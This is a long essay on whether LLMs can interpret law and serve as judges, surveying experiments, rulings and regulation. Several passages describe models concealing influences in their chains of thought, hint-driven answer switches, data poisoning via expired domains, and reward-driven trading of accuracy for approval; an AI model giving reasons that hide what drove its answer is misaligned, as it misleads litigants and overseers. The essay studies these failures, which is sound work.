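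### The letter of a rule and its purpose

A formalist can apply a rule without reading it literally. For example, a restaurant might put up a sign that says "No Dogs Permitted" to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog, and someone else brings a badly behaved monkey. Read literally, the rule excludes the guide dog and allows the monkey, but its purpose supports the opposite result.

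Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested people and models on cases like these. Earlier work had found that LLMs weighed both text and purpose, much as people do, but the models might have memorised the published cases. So Nunes and colleagues wrote matching cases that appeared only after the models' training ended. In one, a disabled customer brings a service dog and another customer brings a squawking parrot. They collected judgments from 115 people and from 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2.

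All four models still responded to text and purpose. The researchers had meant the new cases to be equivalent to the old ones, but people gave the rule's text slightly less weight in the new cases, and so did every model. This shared shift is hard to attribute to memorisation. Evidently both people and models were responding to a difference that the researchers had missed.

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Afrouzi, 2024) argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be undesirable as a judge, because its predictions would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. The results on the new cases suggest that what the models learned carries over to unfamiliar facts. They don't settle whether the models are judging, since Afrouzi's objection would apply even to a perfect predictor.

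In later tests, Nunes and colleagues changed the instructions and reversed the rating scale, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree". They used small, cheap models that institutions might be more likely to run at scale, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 Mini. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's never fell below 0.775, and the median was about 0.91.

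They also ran one of the few tests in this area on models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, varying how much each model reasoned before it answered. All the models still responded to both a rule's text and its purpose, and for most of them extra reasoning made no detectable difference. But the more Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned, the less weight it gave to the text. Neither Posner and Saran nor Katz and Zamir are known to have compared judges with models released after 2025, so it is not yet clear whether the 2026 models are as rigid about equity.

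These results are compatible with Katz and Zamir's. Letting in the guide dog requires only a sensible reading of the rule, but sparing the tenant who was in hospital may require a judge to accept that the lease covers her and still refuse to enforce it. The models seem fairly good at the first task and poor at the second. Nunes and colleagues also compared the models with members of the public judging simple house rules, which is weak evidence of how the models would read a tax statute.

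### Whether the same question gets the same answer

Other evidence suggests that the models are much less consistent. Harvard Law School reported in 2025 that Carissa Chen, a student of law and economics, had put 100 historical questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, all versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. She made more than 800,000 queries, about 500 per question for each model. She found that the models' answers shifted over time, whereas a person asked whether a tomato is a vegetable will probably give the same answer six months later. The answers also shifted when she added irrelevant remarks, such as that red is the best colour in the world.

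Nunes and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested the effect of time pressure. People who have only four seconds to judge a case rely more on a rule's purpose than people who have to wait 15 seconds. The researchers told the models either that they had four seconds or that they must reflect for 15, though neither instruction changed how long the models took. The instructions had no effect on the judgments of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, but they changed those of all four newer, smaller models, in two cases in the opposite direction from people's.

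Models look robust in one set of experiments and arbitrary in another, and the type of case explains much of the difference. In half of Nunes and colleagues' cases, the rule's text and purpose lead to the same answer, as with an unruly dog or a customer with no animal. Nearly everyone agrees about these cases, which raises the correlations. Averaging many ratings also hides changes from one run to the next. Chen used questions that had needed interpreting, and a single answer to one of those can easily be different the next time. Litigation is more like Chen's test, because people mostly litigate close cases and each litigant gets one answer.

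A court could manage some of this instability by fixing the version of the model it uses, recording the exact prompt, and running each question many times with different wording. If the answers split, the court would know that the question was close, at least for that model. Fixing the version wouldn't help if someone had already tampered with the training data. Chen cited work by Google researchers suggesting that anyone could plant false content in that data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains. An insurer would have a motive to do this if thousands of its policies depended on how one word was interpreted.

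These precautions don't determine which model a court should use. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or an option to either perform or pay damages. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that this debate now extends to AI systems, so choosing a model now requires legal judgment. If one model always treated contracts as promises and another always treated them as options, each would look consistent when tested alone, but they could give opposite advice about whether to break a contract.

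### What a word ordinarily means

Some judges have begun using LLMs for a narrower purpose. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, had a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom is a textualist, who interprets a legal text by its ordinary meaning when it was written. He told the Harvard panel that he had first checked dictionaries but couldn't find a clear test in them. He and his law clerk, Alana Frederick, then tried ChatGPT, at first for fun.

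His separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* proposed that judges consider whether LLMs might inform their reading of legal texts. The court had decided the case on other grounds, so his analysis did not affect the result, as Colorado Lawyer (2026) explains. He argued that LLMs learn from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, and so may reflect how people use a word better than a dictionary does. He doesn't want judges to ask a chatbot the question they have to decide, partly because doing so feels wrong to him. Frederick thinks the practice might also be unconstitutional.

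Daniel Ho, who studies the use of AI in courts, objects in Stanford Law School's *All rise for JudgeGPT* that a chatbot isn't "a lookup engine for American English". Developers train it partly on people's ratings, so its account of "landscaping" may mix common usage with the raters' preferences. Its training text is also mostly recent, which makes it unreliable for determining what a word meant to legislators a century ago.

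In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) argue against the hope that evidence from LLMs will leave less room for judges' own choices, because inferring ordinary meaning takes discretion at every stage. In the trampoline case, a judge has to choose a model, decide whether to ask what landscaping is or whether a trampoline is landscaping, and decide what to do if the answers differ. The University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People* similarly warns that a model's answers can make an instinctive reaction look authoritative.

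They also argue that applying a legal term is a normative act. Colorado Lawyer notes that courts usually resolve ambiguity about insurance coverage in favour of the policyholder. In the trampoline case, if half of English speakers would call the trampoline landscaping, that doctrine would probably decide the case for the installer. The doctrine rests on a judgment about who should bear the risk of unclear wording, and courts cannot make that judgment by counting how people use the word.

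Pruss and Allen's last objection is that crowdsourcing the meaning of law lacks democratic legitimacy. Citizens elect the legislators who choose a statute's words, but not the people whose writing ends up in a training set. This seems less persuasive than their other arguments. Judges already consult dictionaries, whose editors are also unelected, and a fact about usage can be relevant evidence without having any authority. The objection becomes much stronger if a judge treats the model's answer as settling the case.

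*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2026) defends a related use of LLMs, which is to estimate what ordinary people think. Courts often say what a "reasonable person" would do or believe without any data on this. Frederick likewise doesn't object to a model being a prediction engine, provided that it learns from experiments on how people understand language. Someone would need to check the model's estimates against surveys, but a court that already has a survey on the question it is deciding doesn't need the model. The proposal therefore depends on whether a model that matches the surveys on some questions can be trusted on questions that haven't been surveyed, and Chen's results give some reason for doubt. Chen suggests the more modest use of treating agreement among many models, under many wordings, as a possible sign that a meaning is clear. The models agree in this way on whether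 a car is a vehicle.

### Is formalism a merit or a defect?

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber argues that textualists should welcome a formalist AI judge. He imagines a new republic in which elected legislators write the laws and an LLM called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can describe a plan to Judge.AI before acting, and it tells them exactly how it would rule if they were later prosecuted. Kieffaber thinks that textualists value their method above all for its predictability, and that Judge.AI would be perfectly predictable. In his view, anyone who objects that its rulings might be unjust is a moralist and no longer a textualist.

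Predictability is valuable. It lets a shopkeeper plan around what the law forbids, and it lets two people who do the same thing expect the same treatment. Judge.AI resembles the oracle that Hadfield and Weingast set aside in their model, with the objections about cost removed. But Kieffaber asks readers to assume that Judge.AI works, and an actual model that changed its answer after an update, or after a remark about the colour red, would lack predictability, the one quality that was supposed to recommend it.

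Evidence about human judges also supports formalism. In experiments described in Reason, judges considered whether a jail's policy of strip-searching every new inmate was constitutional. They were more likely to strike it down when the plaintiff was a female student arrested at a protest than when the plaintiff was a man arrested for a violent crime. The judges knew that their ruling would cover all inmates either way, so the difference can't be defended as equity, which fits a rule to one person's circumstances. A model that ignores such details about the plaintiff does better than these judges did.

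Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite view, that judges' apparent weakness is a strength because a judge can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They treat it as a clue that GPT-4o decided like a law student. Unless students are better judges than professionals, they reason, GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals. Posner made the same point in a 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, when he asked whether his audience would want law students as judges.

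The inference is weak. Most people would rather have an experienced judge than a student for reasons such as skill in managing a trial or assessing a witness, and the experiment tested none of these. Students could be worse judges overall and still be right to disregard a war criminal's charm. The general argument for equity is much better. Legislators, like designers of reward functions, can't foresee every case, so somebody has to deal with the ones they missed, such as that of the tenant who was in hospital.

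Kieffaber's choice between formalists and moralists also leaves out much of the law, including the discretion it gives judges. Norton points out that bankruptcy judges have a limited power to "do equity". South Dakota tells its judges to weigh a dispute's connections to different states. When the law grants such discretion, a judge who uses it is applying the law, and an AI system that can only follow rules would get the law wrong. A textualist can hold this view without a complete theory of the good.

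Norton also describes what she does when the law leaves her no discretion and she dislikes the result. Before ruling, she warns the lawyers that they may regret the decision and suggests that they settle. If they don't, she follows the law reluctantly, but she may add a footnote saying that a higher court's precedent binds her and urging that court to reconsider. Her decision is as formalist as GPT-4o's would be, but the people who can change the rule learn that it is causing problems. A court could instruct a model to flag such cases. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the model would need that instruction, because models told to follow the law mostly left justice out of their reasoning as well as their decisions.

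In some cases, the law doesn't settle the answer and the considerations on each side are about equal. A model might decide these no worse than a judge would. Posner would still leave them to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His preference is about who should answer for the decision, so a more accurate model wouldn't give him a reason to change it.

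## Whether a model's stated reasons can count as legal reasons

Judges answer for their decisions mostly by giving written reasons. LLMs can also write reasons, often polished enough to pass for a judge's. Whether a model's reasons can count as legal reasons depends on what legal reasons are for, and on whether they have to be what actually produced the decision.

### What written reasons do

Suppose a tenant pays her rent a day late because she was in hospital, and a court evicts her. The judge writes that the lease allows eviction for any late payment and that illness is no excuse.

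The tenant can appeal on the ground that local law does excuse illness. The appeal court can decide this without knowing the judge's motive, because it only has to check whether the stated reason is legally correct. But if the judge ruled against her because of her accent, she has a much better ground of appeal and can't learn of it from the opinion. The judge's motive also matters if she wins and the appeal court sends the case back, because a judge who never relied on the point about illness can evict her again for some other reason.

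Reasons also bind later decisions. The next tenant who falls ill will want to know whether the rule about illness protects him, and his lawyer will cite the opinion whatever the first judge's motives were. A stated reason can serve as precedent even if it didn't cause the first decision, but it has to affect later ones. If judges cite the rule and then decide as they would have anyway, it has little force as precedent.

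Finally, reasons show the losing party that the court heard her argument. This function depends most on whether the stated reasons actually influenced the decision. The judge didn't have to accept the tenant's argument, but it must have had some chance of changing the result. If the judge had already decided on eviction and added the paragraph about illness afterwards, that paragraph would show only that someone had read her papers.

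Even a true account of the causes isn't always enough. US lenders must give applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit, and the regulation advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that a notice can follow this advice and still be useless. If each of five problems would have led to refusal on its own and the notice lists only four, the lender will still refuse an applicant who fixes those four.

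### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in law an unfaithful explanation can look principled while concealing bias. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that didn't. If a judge decided because of the tenant's accent but wrote only about illness, the explanation would be both incomplete and unsound.

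Most of the evidence concerns chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to find the perimeter without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, looked for hidden influences in 12 reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. All 12 are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer.

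Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. Young asks again, adding a false statement that the model chose D in an earlier conversation, and the model answers D. Nothing else changed, so the statement probably caused the switch. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the statement. If the reasoning presents D as the result of working through the chemistry, Young counts it as unfaithful. A court could accidentally create the same situation by giving a model a file that includes an earlier provisional ruling for the landlord.

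The models switched to the answer this hint suggested 650 times and acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of those cases. Across the five hints that added text to the question, they switched 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and varied little with model size.

Acknowledgement rates depend heavily on the counting method. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Claude classified 53.9% of the affected chains as acknowledging that they relied on this hint, but a second method, which accepted any chain containing certain key phrases, gave 97.3%. Most likely, the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own work. An earlier study with less explicit hints found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for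 DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question without a hint only once, and the weakest hint, which only reordered the options, produced 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches after the earlier-conversation hint would have happened anyway, and none of those chains acknowledged the hint, the acknowledgment rate for that hint would rise from 35.5% to about 50%, which would still be a poor record for a court.

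Litigants might see even less of a model's reasoning than Young did. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short, which may explain part of the gap. But the final answer corresponds to a published opinion, so a court that released only the answer would withhold most of the evidence about what influenced the model.

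*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends chains of thought against tests of this kind. It found that a chain that never mentions a hint can still carry the hint's influence to the answer, so the chain may be incomplete but still relevant. This helps researchers who want to know whether the text matters at all, but not the tenant, who can't dispute an influence that the chain doesn't mention.

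These failures also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that researchers have found frontier models answering "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. A court could run a similar check by giving a model the same dispute twice, with the parties' names swapped the second time.

### Citing a law without depending on it

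A legal opinion names the authority it rests on, which gives researchers something specific to test. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) kept the facts of each case the same and changed the law that seven open-weight models had to apply. Suppose prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. The researchers would ask a model whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applied the articles properly would probably answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

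When instructed to name the governing authority, the models named the right one 66.7% to 100% of the time. Their verdicts changed with the authority less often, in 30.0% to 76.7% of human-rights and US Supreme Court cases and 43.3% to 50.0% of cases about confidentiality agreements.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. The researchers therefore also looked at cases where the two correct answers differed. For the confidentiality agreements, they had 12 such cases per model, and the verdicts changed in 50.0% to 66.7% of them.

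Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a model naming an authority is weak evidence that its verdict depends on that authority. However, ordinary error could produce similar figures. The models' accuracy on the confidentiality agreements was between 57.7% and 76.7%. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of two questions with opposite answers, its verdicts will differ when it gets both right or both wrong, which happens 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Across the models' range of accuracy, this calculation gives 51% to 64%, close to the observed range. The experiment therefore shows that models can cite the right law and still apply it wrongly, but not that they ignored the law. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

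In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models' choice among five possible holdings changed at most 21.7% of the time. This is limited evidence that the models ignore precedent, because a good lawyer could often have chosen the right holding from the rest of the passage too.

Checking a model's reasons is harder than checking its citations. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a reviewer can look up a citation to see whether it exists, but nothing in a text reveals a controlling precedent it omits. Finding such an omission requires redoing the research. The tenant would notice if an opinion ignored her argument, but she has no comparable way to notice an influence on the decision that the opinion leaves out. A second model may not be a reliable checker. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*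 (2026), LLMs judged whether passages from human-rights cases were sufficient to explain the outcomes. Their agreement with a legal expert was mostly only fair, and the sample of 30 documents makes even that result uncertain.

### Posner's three obstacles

In his April 2026 lecture, Posner named three obstacles to replacing judges with AI, according to the University of Chicago Law School. The first is that models can't reliably explain their decisions, because the reasons they give may not be what produced those decisions. The second is that judging is part of a complex institution, in which courts supervise one another, deal with other jurisdictions and respond to political and social pressure. He called the third the "paradox of the official story". Judges' opinions justify decisions in formal legal terms, which may not be how the judges reached them. Models learn from these opinions,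 so they may pick up the rhetoric of judging but not how judges actually decide.

The third obstacle weakens the first, because if judges routinely leave their real motives out of their opinions, unfaithful reasons can't by themselves disqualify a model. The war-crimes experiment, in which sympathy for the defendant swayed judges, suggests that human opinions do have this problem. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Cox (2026) discuss the related point that people, too, often struggle to explain their decisions, especially when a judge is unsure what she ought to do.

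Whether learning only the official account of legal decisions is a defect depends on what that account leaves out. A model misses something valuable if the account omits experience and a sense of when a rule is too harsh. But the model may be better off if the account omits prejudice, though it could still learn prejudice from the pattern of outcomes.

Judges still differ from models in some respects. At a hearing, a judge's questions often reveal what troubles her, and the lawyers can respond before she rules. She can face discipline for misconduct. She signs her opinions, so lawyers can compare hundreds of her decisions over her career and hold her to the rules she has announced. None of this guarantees that an opinion is candid, but it gives her reasons to be candid.

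Writing can also change a judge's mind, when she finds that she can't justify the result she intended. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) suggests that asking a model to explain itself may affect its decision too, though Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons had little effect on models. Asking a model for its reasons after it has decided is less informative, because its answer is unlikely to come from introspection.

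A court can test a model in a way it can't test a judge, by having the model decide the same case thousands of times with one fact changed and no memory of earlier decisions. If removing every sign of a tenant's accent changed the verdict, she would have evidence that her accent affected the decision, which a written opinion would not have given her. To get that evidence, she would need access to the same version of the model and the same prompt, and probably an expert to run the tests.

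Professional discipline and career incentives are harder to replace. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but the model has no career to protect. It doesn't carry a rule it stated in one case into the next unless somebody puts the rule in its prompt. A court that used a model would need to keep the model's past reasons, supply them in later cases, and test whether they affected its decisions.

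### The internal point of view

Hart thought that the officials of a legal system must take the internal point of view towards its rules. A judge who is careful only for fear of discipline does not take it. People who take this view treat a rule as binding on themselves and also, in Hart's words, "use the rules as standards for the appraisal of their own and others' behaviour". Drivers who take this view of red lights, for example, criticise themselves and others for driving through them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts such people with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's imagined "bad man", who cares about the law only as a prediction of what will happen to him.

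*Superintelligence and Law* describes two advantages of AI agents with an internal point of view. They would obey the law even without sanctions, and they might respect its spirit as well as its letter, for example by not filing a hopeless appeal to put off paying a debt.

Hart didn't think everybody had to take this view. In his account, a legal system can exist even if ordinary people obey out of fear or habit, as long as officials accept its basic rules as common standards for their own and each other's work. For AI, this means the retailer's purchasing agent could be a bad man without threatening the legal system, but a judge could not. A judge with an internal point of view also has a reason to test her draft against the rule she cites, and to change the result if it doesn't fit.

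### Whether an optimiser can follow a norm

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that LLMs trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback can't be governed by norms at all. The argument has five main steps:

1. Norms apply to situations that nobody foresaw, so no finite list of rules can replace them.
2. A system governed by a norm must treat some violations as forbidden, whatever it would gain from them. Sarma calls this incommensurability.
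3. It must also have an alarm that stops it when it is about to cross such a boundary. The alarm can't work by reasoning, because faulty reasoning may be the very thing it has to catch, and a second monitor to check the first would need a third.
4. Training combines everything that human raters care about into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction.
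5. The system always produces the output that scores highest. A refusal is just another output, which it produces when refusing scores best, so nothing ever makes it stop.

Sarma concludes that no amount of scale or further training of this kind will help. On this view, the reasoning can't constrain the conclusion because the same process generates both. Adding a safety filter doesn't help either, because it manages the system from outside.

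One objection is that people also optimise, because evolution shaped them to do so. Sarma replies that evolution produced mental mechanisms that run on their own logic, without calculating reproductive fitness at every step. But the same may be true of an LLM. Training adjusts the model to raise a score, but in use the model normally calculates only how probable each next piece of text is. Training could in principle produce a model that was almost certain to refuse whenever a boundary was at stake, whatever else the prompt offered. Sarma is right that clever prompting often gets past current models' refusals, but that doesn't prove that no model could refuse reliably.

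The second step also requires something that the law doesn't always require. Under South Dakota's choice-of-law standard, for example, judges must weigh several connections against each other. Sarma accepts that no outside observer could ever confirm that a system has the required alarm, so a court couldn't confirm that a human judge has it either.

Another reply accepts Sarma's conclusion but denies that legal order needs norm-responsive agents. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, self-interest alone keeps the buyers in the boycott and the seller honest. A system that gives up accuracy to gain 101 points will also pay a debt to avoid losing 101 points, so the law can govern it by penalizing it or its owner heavily enough for breaches.

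Even if this reply is right, an agent that responds only to incentives still leaves the tiny supplier unpaid, and somebody has to improve enforcement or raise the penalties as agents get better at avoiding detection. The reply also barely addresses judges. In the model, buyers can rely on rulings only if the rulings don't depend on what the person giving them stands to gain. An AI judge that responded only to incentives would write whatever reasons were most likely to survive an appeal. Reviewers who reran its cases with one fact changed could make false reasons riskier, but someone would still have to decide what those reviewers should penalise, and why.

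### Reasoning that can be checked

A court or company can avoid much of the problem of hidden causes by having a program decide through recorded steps. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM translates a commercial contract once into a graph of conditions, price brackets and formulas. For each transaction, a small LLM picks the relevant clauses and passes the facts to ordinary software, which calculates the result and records which conditions and brackets it applied.

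Sójka and Kowalczyk tested the system on 400 synthetic transactions under four real contracts. It was right 99.5% of the time, while LLMs that read the whole contract for every transaction scored between 58.0% and 82.8%. The gap was widest for a transport contract with 76 branches and price brackets, where the system scored 98% and the LLMs between 22% and 46%. The LLMs rarely got the arithmetic wrong, but they often used the wrong figures, such as the rate for a different weight class.

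Sójka and Kowalczyk work for the company that makes the system, and they acknowledge that giving the LLMs only the relevant clauses would have been a fairer comparison. Still, in disputes of this kind, the software's record serves most of the purposes of legal reasons. A customer who thinks a delivery cost too much can see which bracket the software used and dispute the weight. Given the same facts and clauses, the software will calculate the same price again.

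An LLM decided what each clause meant when it translated the contract, but the software's record doesn't show why it chose one reading over another. A mistake in the translation affects every later transaction until somebody corrects it, so Sójka and Kowalczyk recommend that people review the translation of high-value contracts. Both of the system's errors in the test also came from the small LLM, which once chose the wrong clause and once passed on incomplete facts.

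Making the system checkable in this way limits what it can cover. It can't yet handle open-ended standards such as "reasonable care", or defeasible reasoning, in which a general rule gives way to exceptions that may emerge only in argument. It could show exactly why the tenant's payment counts as a day late under the lease, but it couldn't take her argument about the hospital into account unless somebody had already written in an exception for illness. A court could use such a program to work out the dates and the money owed, and have a judge decide whether her illness excused the late payment and give reasons for the decision.

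## Who may decide: courts, arbitrators and delegation to AI

A judge may be better than software at deciding whether illness excused the tenant's late rent, but her authority to decide it comes from her office, not her skill. A retired judge may be just as skilled but can no longer order an eviction.

Judges get their power from public appointment. A tenant has to obey a judge's ruling even if she never agreed to let that judge decide her case. Arbitrators, who are private decision-makers, get their power from the parties' consent, usually through a clause in a contract. In a newer arrangement, software enforces the contract terms. The parties put money under a program's control and agree that it will pay whichever side an AI system names as the winner.

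How much decision-making power someone can delegate depends partly on where that power comes from. A judge can't delegate her office, even if both parties want her to. Parties to an arbitration can agree to much more delegation, within limits that courts apply when the winner asks for help collecting the award. If software pays the winner automatically, the winner may never need that help, so a court may never apply those limits.

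### What judges use AI for

Federal judges in the United States use AI mostly for research. In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 of them, and 112 replied. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 61.6% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% used AI for legal research. Only 22.4% used AI weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

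The 61.6% figure depends partly on how the researchers asked. It counts judges who ticked any tool on a list, which included the AI features of the legal database Westlaw. When asked what they used AI for, 50.9% said they didn't use it in their work at all. Some judges probably don't think of a Westlaw search as using AI. The margin of error, about 9 percentage points either way, also doesn't account for the possibility that judges with strong views were more likely to reply.

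Few judges reported anything close to delegating a decision. 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in a case, 4.5% used it to "inform decisions", and 1.8%, or about two judges, used it to "make decisions". Since "make decisions" could mean anything from setting a hearing date to deciding who wins, these answers are weak evidence that any judge has delegated a case to AI.

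Research can still shape a decision, because it determines which precedents a judge reads. One judge in the survey described a law clerk who, after finishing a memo, asked an AI tool out of curiosity to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake. Any real precedents it left out would have been harder to spot than the fake ones.

According to Williams, the New York court system's advisory committee on AI concluded that judges may delegate drafting but not judgment. The court system's interim policy also treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research. Approval by its technology division means only that a tool is safe to run on court computers, so judges still have to work out whether it does a particular task well.

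The line is reasonable but hard to maintain, because writing an opinion can change a judge's mind in a way that editing a fluent draft may not. Law clerks have long drafted opinions, which creates the same risk. But a clerk usually starts from the judge's view of the case, while a judge who gives an AI tool the file and asks for an opinion may not have formed a view yet.

### Three rulings that leave the question open

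In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit commented on a district judge's use of AI while reversing him on other grounds in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. The judge had struck down a Texas ban on paid "vote harvesting", in which campaign workers try to win votes in person while voters have their ballots in front of them. He had also told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI to supplement his work on a case about Texas election law. In a footnote, the court wrote that it was uncertain whether this was the same case, and added that the public must not perceive that "federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools".

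The footnote played no part in the result, so it doesn't bind other courts. It also concerns perceived legitimacy, and a judge who did all his own thinking could still create the wrong impression by giving an interview. Judges who want to avoid such a footnote might stop talking about the tools they use, which would leave the parties knowing less.

The second ruling came from T. Matthew Phillips's lawsuit against Mari Parlade, a Nevada state judge. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause*, Phillips was a party to a family law case before Parlade and claimed that she relied on AI to craft her rulings. US judges have absolute immunity from suits like his, even for malicious rulings, unless the act wasn't judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought fell within both exceptions.

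The federal court rejected this in August 2026 and dismissed the case for good. It reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that this ruling concerned a case before the judge, as quoted in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* (Berman, 2026). Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that she used AI. The court also didn't decide whether such use would be lawful, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. Immunity limits lawsuits against judges, but it doesn't make the ruling correct, and a party who thinks a machine decided the case can still raise that on appeal.

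The fullest discussion is in the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), decided on 31 July. Two divorced parents disagreed about whether their children should stay at an expensive private school while the father pursued further appeals. An acting (temporary) judge had ruled that they should. The father's lawyers then found 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's judgment. Some real cases were cited with the wrong reference, some quotations combined passages from different cases, and one case, which the judgment relied on in five paragraphs, didn't exist.

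All three appeal judges upheld the order, and two declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that an AI hallucination was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, since he hadn't yet had a chance to answer. She wrote that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that this breached section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court. *The right to a human judge*, by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, notes that this remark isn't binding precedent because the decision didn't depend on it.

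Opperman also had to consider how a fake precedent affects a judgment. Earlier that month, India's Supreme Court had held in *Singh* that a decision is void if even "an iota" of hallucinated material enters the decision-making, whether or not it affected the result. The Law Society of South Africa's bulletin *The Changing Legal Landscape* (2026) explains that Opperman didn't follow this approach. She reconsidered the matter herself under real law, reached the same result, and referred the acting judge's conduct to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers.

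India's rule is easier to apply, because nobody has to prove what influenced the judge. It also gives every judge a strong reason to check citations. But the winning party suffers for the judge's breach, which in this case would have meant more litigation over where two children went to school. Opperman's approach seems fairer to the parties where an appeal court can promptly decide the matter again, provided the judge faces consequences separately.

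### Proving that a machine decided

Opperman found no reported case in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had delegated legal reasoning or an outcome to generative AI. This is limited evidence that it hasn't happened, because a judge who did so would have little reason to mention it and the parties would have few ways to find out.

Webber Wentzel argues that South Africans have a right to a human judge but can hardly enforce it. The constitution provides for the appointment of a qualified "woman or man" who swears an oath, and the Constitutional Court has held that a fair hearing includes proper consideration by the court. But judges' deliberations are confidential, and courts presume that judges honour their oath unless someone produces cogent evidence otherwise. Most of that evidence would be in drafts and notes that no litigant can demand. The errors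 in *FJL v TGO* came to light only because the father's lawyers checked the citations. If a judge delegated the whole decision to a tool that cited real cases, litigants would probably find no evidence of it.

Guidance differs on whether judges should disclose their use of AI. Judges in England and Wales generally don't have to describe their preparatory work, including any use of AI, and under New Zealand's guidance, judges need not disclose using a chatbot. But a Council of Europe body issued guidelines in December 2025 stating that parties have a right to know which elements of a decision generative AI assisted with. According to media reports cited by the law firm Webber Wentzel, a draft policy for South African courts would require judges to name the AI tool they used and describe any material contribution it made.

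A duty to disclose AI use wouldn't catch a judge who was willing to lie, but it would change what a litigant has to prove. Showing that a judge's statement about AI use was false is easier than reconstructing how the judge thought. The duty would also help honest judges, who could say they used a tool to summarise a transcript without seeming to admit wrongdoing.

### Regulating the tool: the EU and China

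The rulings above all reviewed a judge's conduct after the fact, while the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the tools in advance. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The list also covers similar systems in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from published judgments, and tools that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can also be excluded.

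A high-risk system is allowed, but the company that supplies it has to manage its risks, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and let people oversee and override it. A court that uses the system has to assign that oversight to people with suitable training. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that people must make the final decisions. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

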